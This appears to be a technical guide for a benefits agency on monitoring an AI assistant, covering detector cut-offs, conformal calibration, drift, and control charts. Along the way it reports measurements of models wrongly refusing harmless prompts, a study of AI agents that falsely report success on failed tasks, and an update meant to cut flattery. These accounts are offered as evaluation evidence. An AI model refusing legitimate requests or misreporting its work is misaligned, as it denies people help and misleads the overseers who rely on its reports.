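Partial refusals of harmless prompts count as errors here. A model scores 0.10 if it refuses 18% of the harmless prompts and answers no harmful ones, or if it refuses no harmless prompts and answers 22.5% of the harmful ones. An agency would want to know which kind of model it was buying, so it should report the rate of refused harmless prompts and the rate of answered harmful prompts separately.

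### Recent measurements

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. In August 2026, it tested six models on the same number of prompts each, 7,664, from ten public test sets. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it one. The table shows the share of prompts the models refused in two harmless sets and one harmful set.

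| Model | XSTest (harmless part) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 0.4% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, including the provider's filter | 1.6% | 28.7% | 97.1% |

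Haiku 4.5's refusal rate was only 3 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's on the harmful prompts, but 30 points higher on the harmless ones in FalseReject. Models therefore differ in how well they distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, as well as in how cautious they are.

The last two rows show why a tester should record whether the model or the provider's filter refused a prompt. Anthropic's filter blocked about as many prompts as Opus 5 refused, including 517 that the test sets label harmless. The model might have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway, so the gap between the rows overstates the filter's effect. An agency can rewrite its instructions to the model, but that won't help with prompts the filter blocks.

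Counting stock refusal phrases overestimates refusals for some models and underestimates them for others. Jordan found that this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the method gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because the model refused in a conversational tone.

None of these percentages predicts how often a benefits assistant would refuse claimants' questions. FalseReject uses prompts chosen because they look dangerous, and the older XSTest has become too easy to show differences between models. The agency needs its own set of legitimate questions that resemble improper ones, such as "My husband died, how do I stop his payments?" or "What happens if I lied on the form?"

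A test for wrongful refusal also needs questions the assistant must refuse, or a model that never refuses will get the best score. *RefusalBench* (2026), which shares its name with the test by Muhamed and colleagues but covers biology research, adds 15 such prompts to its main set of 141. Each of the 15 prompts is given five times to each of 19 models, and the threshold for a well-behaved model is refusing at least 95% of the time. Each model gives 75 replies to these prompts, so a model that answers one prompt all five times falls below the threshold.

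Limited access to a chatbot can reduce the size of a test. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) compared new Portuguese chatbots with the one on the government's gov.pt website. The gov.pt chatbot had no API, so the researchers typed in questions by hand and cut the set of questions it should not answer to 61. With a set that small, each mistake changes the error rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

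### Languages and dialects

Content filters can also work less well in languages other than English. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a content filter designed for Singapore, reports tests on 391 cases written by native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Microsoft's commercial filter classified 81% of the Chinese cases correctly, 71% of the Malay and 67% of the Tamil. OpenAI's filter scored 54%, 40% and 36%. Both companies may have improved their filters since.

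Training can remove much of the difference between languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a classifier built for English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.89 for English answers and about 0.01 lower on average for the Indian languages.

Accuracy and F1 still don't show which kind of mistake speakers of a language face. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) measures wrongful blocks and missed harm separately for each language, which is the better practice because a Tamil speaker whose ordinary questions keep getting blocked has a different problem from one who receives abuse that the filter missed. The labels need checking too. *HaloGuard 1.0* found that a widely used benchmark in 17 languages marks too much harmless text as harmful, so a filter that correctly passes such text is scored as having missed harm.

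There is less evidence on dialects. Good multilingual tests are scarce, and *AprielGuard* (2025) made its own by machine-translating English ones. Translated prompts tend to be in standard written language, so they reveal little about how a filter treats slang, regional spelling or messages that switch between two languages. An agency could ask native speakers to write proper and improper questions the way people around them type, then calculate how often the filter blocks proper questions and allows improper ones for each group of speakers.

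## Setting the cut-off

A detector's score leads to a decision only once someone has chosen a cut-off. Suppose the benefits agency has picked one at which its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The day's 10,000 answers then divide as follows:

| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

Precision is 180 ÷ 670, or 27%. Almost three in four flags are false, and 20 abnormal answers pass without a flag.

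### Why most flags are false

Normal answers outnumber abnormal ones by 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate on the normal answers produces more flags than a 90% success rate on the abnormal ones. The same calculation is easier to reuse in the form of odds:

odds that a flagged answer is abnormal = (200 ÷ 9,800) × (90% ÷ 5%) = 18 ÷ 49

The first bracket is the odds before the detector runs. The second says that the detector flags abnormal answers 18 times as often as normal ones. If the detector stays the same and only the base rate changes, precision changes a great deal:

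| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

A vendor that demonstrates this detector on a test set in which half the answers are abnormal can truthfully report a precision of 95%.

Real detectors can do much worse than 27%. In *HALLMARK*, the test of tools for finding invented references, a checker based on GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0% at a base rate of 2%, so about 24 of every 25 flags were false. These figures imply that it was only about twice as likely to flag a bad reference as a good one. The ranking of the tools did not depend on the base rate, so an agency can use a benchmark to choose between detectors, but it needs its own base rate to predict how many flags will be false.

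When abnormal answers are rare, precision depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. Raising the sensitivity of the agency's detector to 100% would increase precision to only 29%, while raising its specificity to 99% would increase precision to 65%.

A cut-off may be good enough even if only 27% of the answers it flags are abnormal. Reviewers who read the 670 flagged answers find 180 abnormal ones, but would find only about 13 in 670 answers picked at random. Whether that justifies reviewing 490 normal answers depends on how much harm a missed abnormal answer would do.

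### Weighing a miss against a needless review

Let p be the probability that an answer is abnormal. If the agency flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false flag), because the review is wasted only if the answer is normal. If the agency leaves it alone, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Flagging is cheaper when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false flag)

which rearranges to

p > C(false flag) ÷ (C(false flag) + C(miss))

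The principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss costs 50 times as much as a needless review, the cut-off is a 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, probability that the answer is abnormal. Reviewers would then check even answers that are 97% likely to be normal.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are abnormal, and missing one is as bad as 50 unnecessary reviews. Reviewing every answer would then mean 9,800 unnecessary reviews, and reviewing none would be as bad as 10,000. Using the detector leads to 490 unnecessary reviews and 20 misses, which together are as bad as 1,490 unnecessary reviews.

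The rule assumes that reviewers correct every abnormal answer they see. If they recognise only half of them, a flag prevents half as much harm, and the cut-off rises to 1 ÷ 26, or about 4%.

It also assumes that p is a calibrated probability, which most detector scores are not. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a practical alternative, which is to try each possible cut-off on a set of graded cases, add up the losses from the errors, and keep the cut-off with the lowest total. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, likewise treats the cut-off for hallucinations as something to calibrate on labelled examples for each deployment.

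An agency that accepts a tool's default cut-off may incur much larger losses than necessary. A common default, Youden's rule, maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity but ignores the base rate and the relative harm of each kind of error. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) applied it to an antibody test in a scenario where 10% of people had the disease and a false positive counted three times as much as a miss. The expected loss was 0.132, compared with 0.049 at the best cut-off. Youden's rule is optimal when the harm of a miss relative to a false positive equals the ratio of normal to abnormal answers. It suits the running example because these ratios are 50 and 49. If a miss counted only four times as much as a needless review, the rule would flag far too many answers.

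### Who chooses the ratio

Someone in the agency has to decide how many needless reviews to accept to avoid one miss, for example 50, and data alone cannot settle this. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, calls decision thresholds "value-laden" because they reflect how the decision-maker weighs one kind of error against the other.

Philadelphia's probation department faced this choice when it commissioned a tool to predict which people on probation would commit a serious crime. According to the US National Institute of Justice, its officials decided that placing a dangerous person in a lower-risk group was 2.6 times as bad as closely supervising someone who didn't need it. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the researchers who built the tool, said that balancing the errors was "not the job of the team's statisticians", since the agency's leaders would have to live with the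 consequences.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes a similar view of AI systems that process personal data. Its guidance *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* says that organisations cannot delegate such issues to data scientists or engineers. Trade-offs need clear lines of accountability, an independent approval process, records that an auditor could follow, and regular reviews, which should consider the views of the people affected. An organisation must still justify its choice when a value is hard to quantify.

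Independent approval matters because the agency pays for needless reviews, while a claimant is usually the one harmed when an abnormal answer is missed. A manager with a long review queue therefore has a reason to set the ratio too low.

Operational pressure can quickly change a cut-off, as it did in British policing. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that a system for matching suspects' faces to custody photographs made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the cut-off, the score required for a match. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the council reversed the change a month later.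 The council and the Home Office have refused to say what cut-off is now in use.

South Wales Police has a rule that makes such a reversal harder to hide. Its policy sets a cut-off of 0.64 for facial recognition and allows officers to lower it only "with a full rationale", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The benefits agency could have its head of policy propose the ratio and someone outside the team that runs the assistant approve it. The agency could then publish the ratio and the reasons for any change.

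People who cannot agree on one ratio can still test how much the disagreement matters. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which applies the cost rule to the allocation of donated kidneys, specified seven ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, and reported results across them. If the benefits agency's leaders cannot choose between 30 and 80, the cut-off lies between 3.2% and 1.2%, and they can test both values on graded answers to see how much the number of flags differs.

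### Opening hours and eligibility

The agency can make a rough estimate of the ratio for each subject, because a single ratio for the whole service would treat a wasted bus journey as being as serious as a lost benefit. A needless review might cost £2 of staff time, for example.

A wrong answer about eligibility could cost someone three months of payments, which is £1,092 at £84 a week. If one person in ten acts on the answer without checking it, the expected loss from a wrong answer is about £109, or roughly 50 times the cost of the review. The cut-off is therefore about a 2% chance that the answer is wrong.

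A wrong opening time might cost someone £16 in fares and wasted time. If half the people who get it make the journey, the expected loss is £8. That is four times the cost of the review, and the cut-off is 20%. An opening-hours answer with a 5% chance of being wrong should go through without a flag, but an eligibility answer with the same chance of being wrong should be flagged.

These sums leave out a good deal. Losing £84 a week does more harm to someone with no savings than £84 of staff time does to the agency, which is a reason to set the eligibility ratio higher than 50. ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) advises organisations to prioritise avoiding errors according to the severity and nature of the risk, and to monitor more often where a wrong output would do more harm. (The guidance is under review following a change in the law.)

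The harm from a false flag also depends on what the flag does. If it only sends a copy of the answer to a reviewer, a false flag takes up a few minutes of staff time, but if it blocks the answer, someone with a proper question gets no reply. A person who asks at 4.40pm whether the office is still open cannot wait for a reviewer, so a guardrail that blocks answers about opening hours needs a much higher cut-off than a review queue does.

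Many answers cover more than one subject, such as opening hours and the rule on savings. The detector should either apply the stricter cut-off to the whole answer or score each claim against the cut-off for that kind of claim.

### Limiting false flags instead

An agency that cannot agree on costs can set a limit on false flags. Split conformal calibration is a way to find the cut-off that keeps to the limit. With an allowance of 5%, it works like this:

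1. People grade a random sample of answers until they have 500 normal ones.
2. The detector scores all 500, and software sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. The cut-off is the score in position k, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here n is 500 and the allowance α is 0.05, so k = ⌈501 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈475.95⌉ = 476.
4. The detector flags any new answer that scores higher than the 476th smallest score.

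If a new normal answer comes from the same process as the 500, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 501 positions among them. Only the top 25 positions lie above the cut-off, so the chance of a false flag is 25 ÷ 501, or 4.99%. Using the 475th score as the cut-off would leave 26 positions above it and a chance of 5.19%, just over the limit.

The argument needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the detector's quality still determines how many outliers it catches. A detector that assigned random scores would still keep to the 5% limit, but it would catch only about 5% of the abnormal answers.

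The limit is also an average over all the sets of 500 answers the agency might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that the true false-flag rate for any one set follows a Beta distribution, which here is Beta(25, 476). The rate will usually fall between about 3% and 7%, or roughly 320 to 700 false flags a day. With 5,000 graded answers, the range narrows to about 4.4% to 5.6%.

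The limit on flagged normal answers applies overall, not to each group of users. If 0.2% of normal answers are in Bengali, the detector could flag every one of them and still stay within a 5% limit. If the agency sets a separate cut-off for each language, the formula requires at least 19 graded normal answers per language for a 5% limit.

Skipping the grading weakens detection. Suppose the agency takes 500 recent answers and assumes that they are all normal. About ten will be abnormal, and if those ten have the highest scores, the cut-off rises. The false-flag rate then falls to about 3%, but more abnormal answers get through. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports this pattern in experiments. It adds that false flags can exceed the limit if the hidden abnormal cases tend to score lower than normal ones. This could happen with a detector that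 looks for disagreement if the assistant repeats an outdated rate in every answer.

### How drift breaks the guarantee

The cut-off is reliable only if new normal answers come from the same process as the 500. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new normal answers together would make no difference. A new grant, a rewritten set of pages or a new model can break this condition. If scores rise, false flags exceed the allowance. If scores fall, the queue gets shorter and misses increase, which is harder to notice.

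Even a change in how the vendor runs the same model can be enough. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They used the method's original form, which returns a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. They varied only the temperature and the numerical precision of the models' weights, which operators often reduce to save memory.

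On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the answer sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings had not changed since calibration. When the settings had changed, the rate averaged 63.9%, and 50.8% for the worst mismatches. The rate fell less on the other three tests, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple pattern that would predict which change lowers it most.

Their tests did not involve flags, but the calibration is the same, so the benefits agency has the same problem if its detector uses the model's probabilities. Japan's DS-920 guideline requires a recheck after a major model update, but a vendor might not count a change of precision as a major update. The contract should name these settings and require notice before they change, so that the agency can grade a fresh sample and recalculate the cut-off. If the agency cannot know which settings will be in use,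 it can calculate a cut-off for each and apply the highest, which keeps false flags within the limit but misses more abnormal answers.

### Guaranteed sensitivity and its price

The same method can guarantee sensitivity if the agency calibrates it on abnormal answers. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) does this for hallucinations in short answers. This seems the better guarantee for a benefits office, since missed abnormal answers do more harm than needless reviews.

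In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested the drawbacks of guaranteeing a detection rate, using a cut-off intended to catch 95% of hallucinations. The detector combined the similarity between answer and source, an entailment model's output, and a word-by-word comparison.

| Test set | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
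| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, answers from several models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval, errors written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

In every test, the calibrated detector caught about 95% of the unsound answers, as intended. On HaluEval it also flagged all the sound answers, because sound and unsound answers had almost the same scores. The WikiBio figure is less certain, since only about 20 of its 238 texts were sound. At the RAGTruth false-flag rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 8,600 of the benefits assistant's answers a day.

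Sinha lowered the target to catching only 80% of the HaluEval errors, but the detector still flagged 90% of sound answers. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, caught 67% of the errors and flagged 7% of the sound answers. No cut-off can make a detector useful if its scores do not separate errors from sound answers, so an agency should check how far the scores overlap before it spends time on calibration.

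The swapped answers were so easy to spot that a detector tested on them could look perfect and still be useless on the mistakes that models actually make.

### Cost, allowance or capacity

The third way to set a cut-off is by how many flags the reviewers can handle. These invented figures for the benefits assistant show how the three methods can give different cut-offs for the same detector. In the last column, a needless review counts as 1 and a miss as 50.

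| Cut-off | Abnormal answers flagged | Normal answers flagged | Flags a day | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 of 200 | 98 (1%) | 218 | 55% | 4,098 |
| 0.7 | 150 of 200 | 196 (2%) | 346 | 43% | 2,696 |
| 0.5 | 180 of 200 | 490 (5%) | 670 | 27% | 1,490 |
| 0.3 | 190 of 200 | 980 (10%) | 1,170 | 16% | 1,480 |
| 0.2 | 194 of 200 | 1,960 (20%) | 2,154 | 9% | 2,260 |

If a missed abnormal answer counts as much as 50 needless reviews, the best cut-off is 0.3, by a small margin. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 catches ten more abnormal answers but adds 490 needless reviews, or 49 for each extra answer caught. With a 5% limit on false flags, the cut-off would be 0.5. If the reviewers can check only 350 answers a day, it has to be 0.7.

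A limit on how many cases can be reviewed implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools?*, Wheeler calculates this ratio for analysts who review the cases that a prediction tool ranks highest, and finds that reviewing the top 1,000 was justified only if a miss was at least 32 times as bad as a false alarm. For the benefits assistant, lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 would catch 30 more abnormal answers but add 294 needless reviews, or about ten for each extra answer caught. By stopping at 0.7, the agency treats a miss as less than about ten times as bad as a needless review, whatever ratio its leaders have signed. It should either find more reviewers or acknowledge that it is using the lower ratio.

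Setting the cut-off by review capacity has another weakness. If the agency reviews the 350 highest-scoring answers each day, the number of flags stays the same even when the search index breaks and 3,000 answers are wrong.

A fixed flag rate is still a fair basis for comparing detectors, because it holds staff time constant. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways to find AI agents that report success on a task they have failed. With 10% of cases flagged, a small classifier based on word counts caught 72% of the false successes, and the best LLM judge caught 13%. Half the classifier's flags were false, so the paper recommends using it to choose cases for human review, not to act alone. At the same flag rate, a detector for the benefits assistant could not reach even that precision. If it flagged 1,000 answers a day and only 200 of that day's answers were abnormal,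 its precision would be at most 20%.

Philadelphia combined two of the methods. Officials used the cost ratio, but they also spent weeks studying caseloads and staffing and decided that about 15% of people on probation should count as high-risk. For a benefits assistant, the cost ratio is the best starting point because it is the only one of the three methods that accounts for what happens to the claimant. An allowance for false flags is more useful for guardrails that block answers, because each false flag denies someone help. The agency should consider capacity last, report it openly as a limit, and decide separately how to staff the queue.

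### Combining several detectors

An agency will normally run several detectors, because a groundedness check, a search for personal data and a test of repeated answers find different faults. The simplest way to combine them is to flag an answer if any detector flags it. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5% of normal answers and their errors are independent, together they would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of normal answers. The benefits assistant would have about 2,200 false flags a day instead of 490.

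Requiring agreement has the opposite effect. Suppose the agency has two detectors, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Abnormal answers flagged | Normal answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 180 of 200 | 490 | 27% |
| Flag if either does ("or") | 198 of 200 | 956 | 17% |
| Flag only if both do ("and") | 162 of 200 | 25 | 87% |

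The "and" rule looks excellent here, but real detectors often miss the same faults and raise the same false alarms, for example when both rely on the same outdated page. A second detector then adds little under either rule. The "and" rule also makes no sense for detectors that look for different faults. Running a cheap check first and sending only the answers it flags to an expensive judge is also an "and" rule, so faults the cheap check misses never reach the judge.

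If the agency flags an answer whenever any detector flags it, it can limit false flags by dividing the total rate it allows among the detectors. If each of five detectors wrongly flags at most 1% of normal answers, together they wrongly flag at most 5%, however their errors are related. The shares need not be equal. An exact check of payment amounts against the reference table should rarely be wrong, so its share can be small, which leaves more for the noisier detectors.

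Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a finer version that also gives weight to several mild warnings. Each detector's score becomes a conformal p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of normal calibration answers that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of normal calibration answers)

If four of the 500 normal answers score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5 ÷ 501, or 1.0%. The software sorts the detectors' p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With four detectors and an overall allowance of 10%, the limits are about 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%, before a small safety margin. The software flags the answer if any p-value is within its limit. One p-value within 1.2% is therefore enough, and so are four just within 4.8%.

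Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combined four measures of disagreement between repeated answers and tested the combination on four open models. With false alarms held at 10%, it caught 57% to 71% of hallucination-prone questions about a given passage and 82% to 91% of those on trivia. Other methods sometimes did better, but by no more than about 4.5 percentage points. Single measures were less dependable. One did best on the passage questions for two of the models but caught only 30% to 57% on trivia. The researchers tuned the limits to reach exactly 10% false alarms instead of relying on the formula, so the results show that the combination detects well but are weaker evidence for the guarantee.

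An agency with enough graded answers can also train a small classifier on all the detectors' scores, so that each answer gets one probability of being abnormal. If two detectors usually agree, the classifier can learn to avoid counting the same warning twice. If the probability is well calibrated, the agency can apply the cost rule to it, with cut-offs of 2% for eligibility and 20% for opening hours. Exact checks for serious faults, such as another person's bank details in an answer, should stay outside the classifier so that reassuring scores from other detectors cannot override them.

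## Finding abnormal patterns across many answers

A cut-off sorts answers one at a time. If staff find 14 abnormal answers in a day's sample instead of the usual eight, the cut-off cannot show whether the increase is due to chance or a new fault. It also cannot show whether Bengali speakers get wrong answers more often than English speakers. To answer either question, the agency needs a log of past answers and a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be chance.

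### What to log

Staff who investigate a bad answer often cannot reproduce it, because the assistant may answer differently when they repeat the question. AIQMI's casebook therefore describes saving a trace, which covers the whole conversation and the steps in between, such as calls to a search tool. For the benefits assistant, a trace should contain at least these entries:

| Log entry | What staff can learn from it |
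|---|---|
| The question and earlier messages | What "And for my son?" referred to |
| The retrieved passages, with the version of each page | Whether "£80 a week" came from an old page or from the model |
| The draft answer and the answer the user saw | Whether a guardrail replaced a good answer |
| Versions of the model, system prompt, search index and detectors | Which change came just before a rise in errors |
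| Each detector's score and the cut-off in force | How many flags another cut-off would have produced |
| Time and language | Whether errors cluster at certain hours or in one language |

These entries are often stored in different systems, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. Staff can link the entries if every entry about the same answer has the same reference number.

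A detailed log is also a privacy risk, because people tell a benefits office about illnesses, debts and violent partners. The AIQMI casebook notes that someone may be happy for an assistant to use their health details but not expect its developers to read them, and it recommends filtering what goes into the log. Removing names is not enough, because timestamps and details of what someone did can still identify that person.

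One compromise is to keep the full text for a limited time, let only reviewers read it, and keep the scores, topics and version numbers for longer. Most of the charts below need only the scores. But staff cannot regrade answers once they have deleted the text. If the agency discovers in December that the assistant has misstated a rule since January, staff would already have deleted most of the affected answers under a 90-day limit, but would still have them under the 12 months that GOV.UK Chat allows.

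### A control chart for the benefits assistant

Suppose staff grade 400 random answers a day and usually find that 2%, or eight, are abnormal. The number varies by chance, so the agency needs to know how high it can go before something is probably wrong. A control chart plots the daily share against an upper limit:

p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.02 + 3√(0.02 × 0.98/400) = 0.02 + 3 × 0.007 = 0.041

Here p is the usual share and n is the number of answers graded. Since 4.1% of 400 is 16.4, the chart gives an alarm at 17 or more abnormal answers. If nothing has changed, this happens on about one day in 300. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a software manual, gives three standard errors as the default. Users can also choose the probability of exceeding the limit and calculate the limit from that.

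The chart rarely gives false alarms but is slow to detect real changes. If the true rate doubles to 4%, staff will find an average of 16 abnormal answers a day, just under the limit. The chance of an alarm is then about 43% on any one day and 82% within three days. If the rate rises to 3%, the daily chance of an alarm is about 10%, so the alarm takes ten days on average. By then the assistant will have given about 1,000 extra abnormal answers.

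Grading 1,600 answers a day would raise the chance of catching a doubling on the first day to about 98%, but it would take four times as many staff hours.

A cheaper option is to chart the detector's flags, because the detector scores all 10,000 answers. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it flags about 670 answers on a normal day, and the same formula gives a limit of 745. If the number of abnormal answers doubled from 200 to 400, the detector would flag about 840 answers, and the chart would almost certainly give an alarm that day.

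The chart of flags works only for faults the detector can catch. A groundedness detector would miss the fault if answers went back to last year's "£80 a week". Correct answers about a new grant could also push the number of flags over the limit. Flags vary more than the formula assumes, because people ask different things on Mondays and Sundays, so the agency should set the limit from the variation it sees in the baseline. The agency needs the chart to spot possible problems quickly and the graded sample to check whether the answers are wrong.

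### Catching small rises sooner

An ordinary control chart looks at each day separately, so it ignores a run of days that are all slightly bad. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from day to day. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a standard version, which for the benefits assistant becomes:

new total = yesterday's total + today's abnormal answers − 9.4, or 0 if that is negative

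The daily count has a standard deviation of 2.8 answers. The 9.4 is the usual eight plus half a standard deviation, so the total tends to fall back to zero when nothing is wrong. The chart gives an alarm when the total exceeds 14, which is five standard deviations. In this invented week, the true rate has risen to 3%:

| Day | Abnormal answers in 400 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.2 |
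| 3 | 14 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 11 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 13 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 9 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 15 | 18.2 |

The CUSUM gives an alarm on day 7, while an ordinary chart would have given none all week because no day reached 17. The total was last at zero just before day 1, which indicates roughly when the trouble began. Staff can compare that date with the version numbers in the log.

The same textbook chapter compares the average time to an alarm for both charts. The second column converts its figures to the running example.

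| Rise in standard deviations | Abnormal rate | Ordinary chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 2% | 370 days | 465 days |
| 0.5 | 2.35% | 155 days | 38 days |
| 1 | 2.7% | 44 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 3.4% | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |

These figures assume the measurements follow a bell curve, but counts averaging only eight are skewed towards high values. The agency's ordinary chart would therefore catch a rise to 2.7% in about three weeks instead of six. The CUSUM would still take roughly half as long as the ordinary chart. The two are about equally fast at catching a doubling, so it makes sense to run both.

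After a repair, the agency can start the total at half the limit instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. This cuts the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4, and the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

CUSUM totals are hard to explain to managers, though. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* compared charts for tracking unnecessary scans and found ordinary charts and moving averages easier to interpret. A weighted moving average, which gives recent days the most weight, detects small rises about as quickly as a CUSUM.

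A CUSUM can also update after every graded answer. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, tested this kind of CUSUM for German hospitals, where the existing yearly checks could take up to a year and a half to lead to action. In a chart designed to detect a rise in abnormal answers from 2% to 4%, each abnormal answer adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.69, to the total and each normal one subtracts about 0.02, so one abnormal answer cancels out about 34 normal ones. To set the limit, Hubig and colleagues simulated many periods in which nothing had changed, recorded the highest total in each, and chose a limit that only a small share of the simulations exceeded. The method worked much better for large hospitals. For hospitals with about seven relevant patients a year, it usually failed to detect a real deterioration within the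 year. A benefits agency would have the same problem with a chart for a language that few people use.

### Replayed questions and changing topics

A rise in abnormal answers may mean that the assistant has got worse or that people are asking harder questions. Suppose 20% of questions are about deadlines, and 5% of the answers to those are abnormal, compared with 1.25% of other answers. The overall rate is then 2%. If a news story raises the share of deadline questions to 50%, the overall rate rises to 3.1%, although the assistant is no worse on any topic. The rise still matters because more people are getting abnormal answers, but staff who look for a recent fault won't find one.

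Replaying a fixed set of questions separates the two explanations. Every night, software sends the assistant the same 500 questions and checks the answers against the reference table. Since the questions stay the same, a lasting fall in the score suggests a problem with the model, the prompt, the index or the reference table. This test would catch last year's "£80 a week" on the first night after the rate changed, if the owner had updated the table.

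A fixed test set becomes less useful as the assistant improves, because the assistant eventually gets almost everything right. For the August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported results on conversations representing difficult real cases, because its earlier tests had become relatively saturated. It warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. The benefits agency could add difficult questions from its own log, but it would still need the random sample to estimate how many live answers are abnormal.

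To detect a change in topics, the agency can have a classifier sort each day's questions and compare the shares with the baseline:

change in topics = half the sum of the absolute changes in each topic's share

If 5% of questions are suddenly about a new winter heating grant and the other topics shrink in proportion, the measured change is 5%. An ordinary significance test is less helpful because, with 10,000 questions a day, it would flag a topic growing from 20% to 21%, which hardly matters. A better alarm level is a little above the largest change the agency saw in ordinary weeks.

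This test needs no graded answers, which helps because reliable labels for live output are often late, expensive or never available, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. But the test can only show that questions have changed, so staff still need to grade some answers on the growing topic.

### Before and after an update

The best time to check for changes in a service's answers is when the supplier updates the model. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The 29 October version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its answers to health questions were about 12% shorter, and its score on the hardest health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100.

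The new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A tester who compared it only with that model would have reported an improvement. Both October versions have the same name, so a log has to include the date or exact version to tell them apart.

Asking both versions the same questions makes a comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version gets 485 of 500 questions right and the new one gets 475. With two separate sets of 500 questions, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. With one shared set, the agency can count only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. Suppose 15 answers went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, these 20 changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Staff can also read the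 15 new errors, which may all involve the same page.

Japan's DS-920 guideline requires a recheck only after a major update, but a replay takes few enough resources to run after every update. The agency can also send a tenth of live questions to the new version for a week. Both versions then receive the same mix of topics, including questions nobody thought to put in the test set.

### Too many charts

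Each added chart makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the agency tracks five measures for each of ten topics, and each of the 50 charts has the same false-alarm rate as the first one. If the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is about one in six. Staff who investigate a false alarm every week will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Raising the limits fixes this but makes real increases much harder to catch. To return to one false alarm in about 300 days across all 50 charts, the limit for a sample of 400 would have to rise from 17 abnormal answers to 22. The chance of catching a doubling in the rate of abnormal answers on any one day would then fall from 43% to about 8%.

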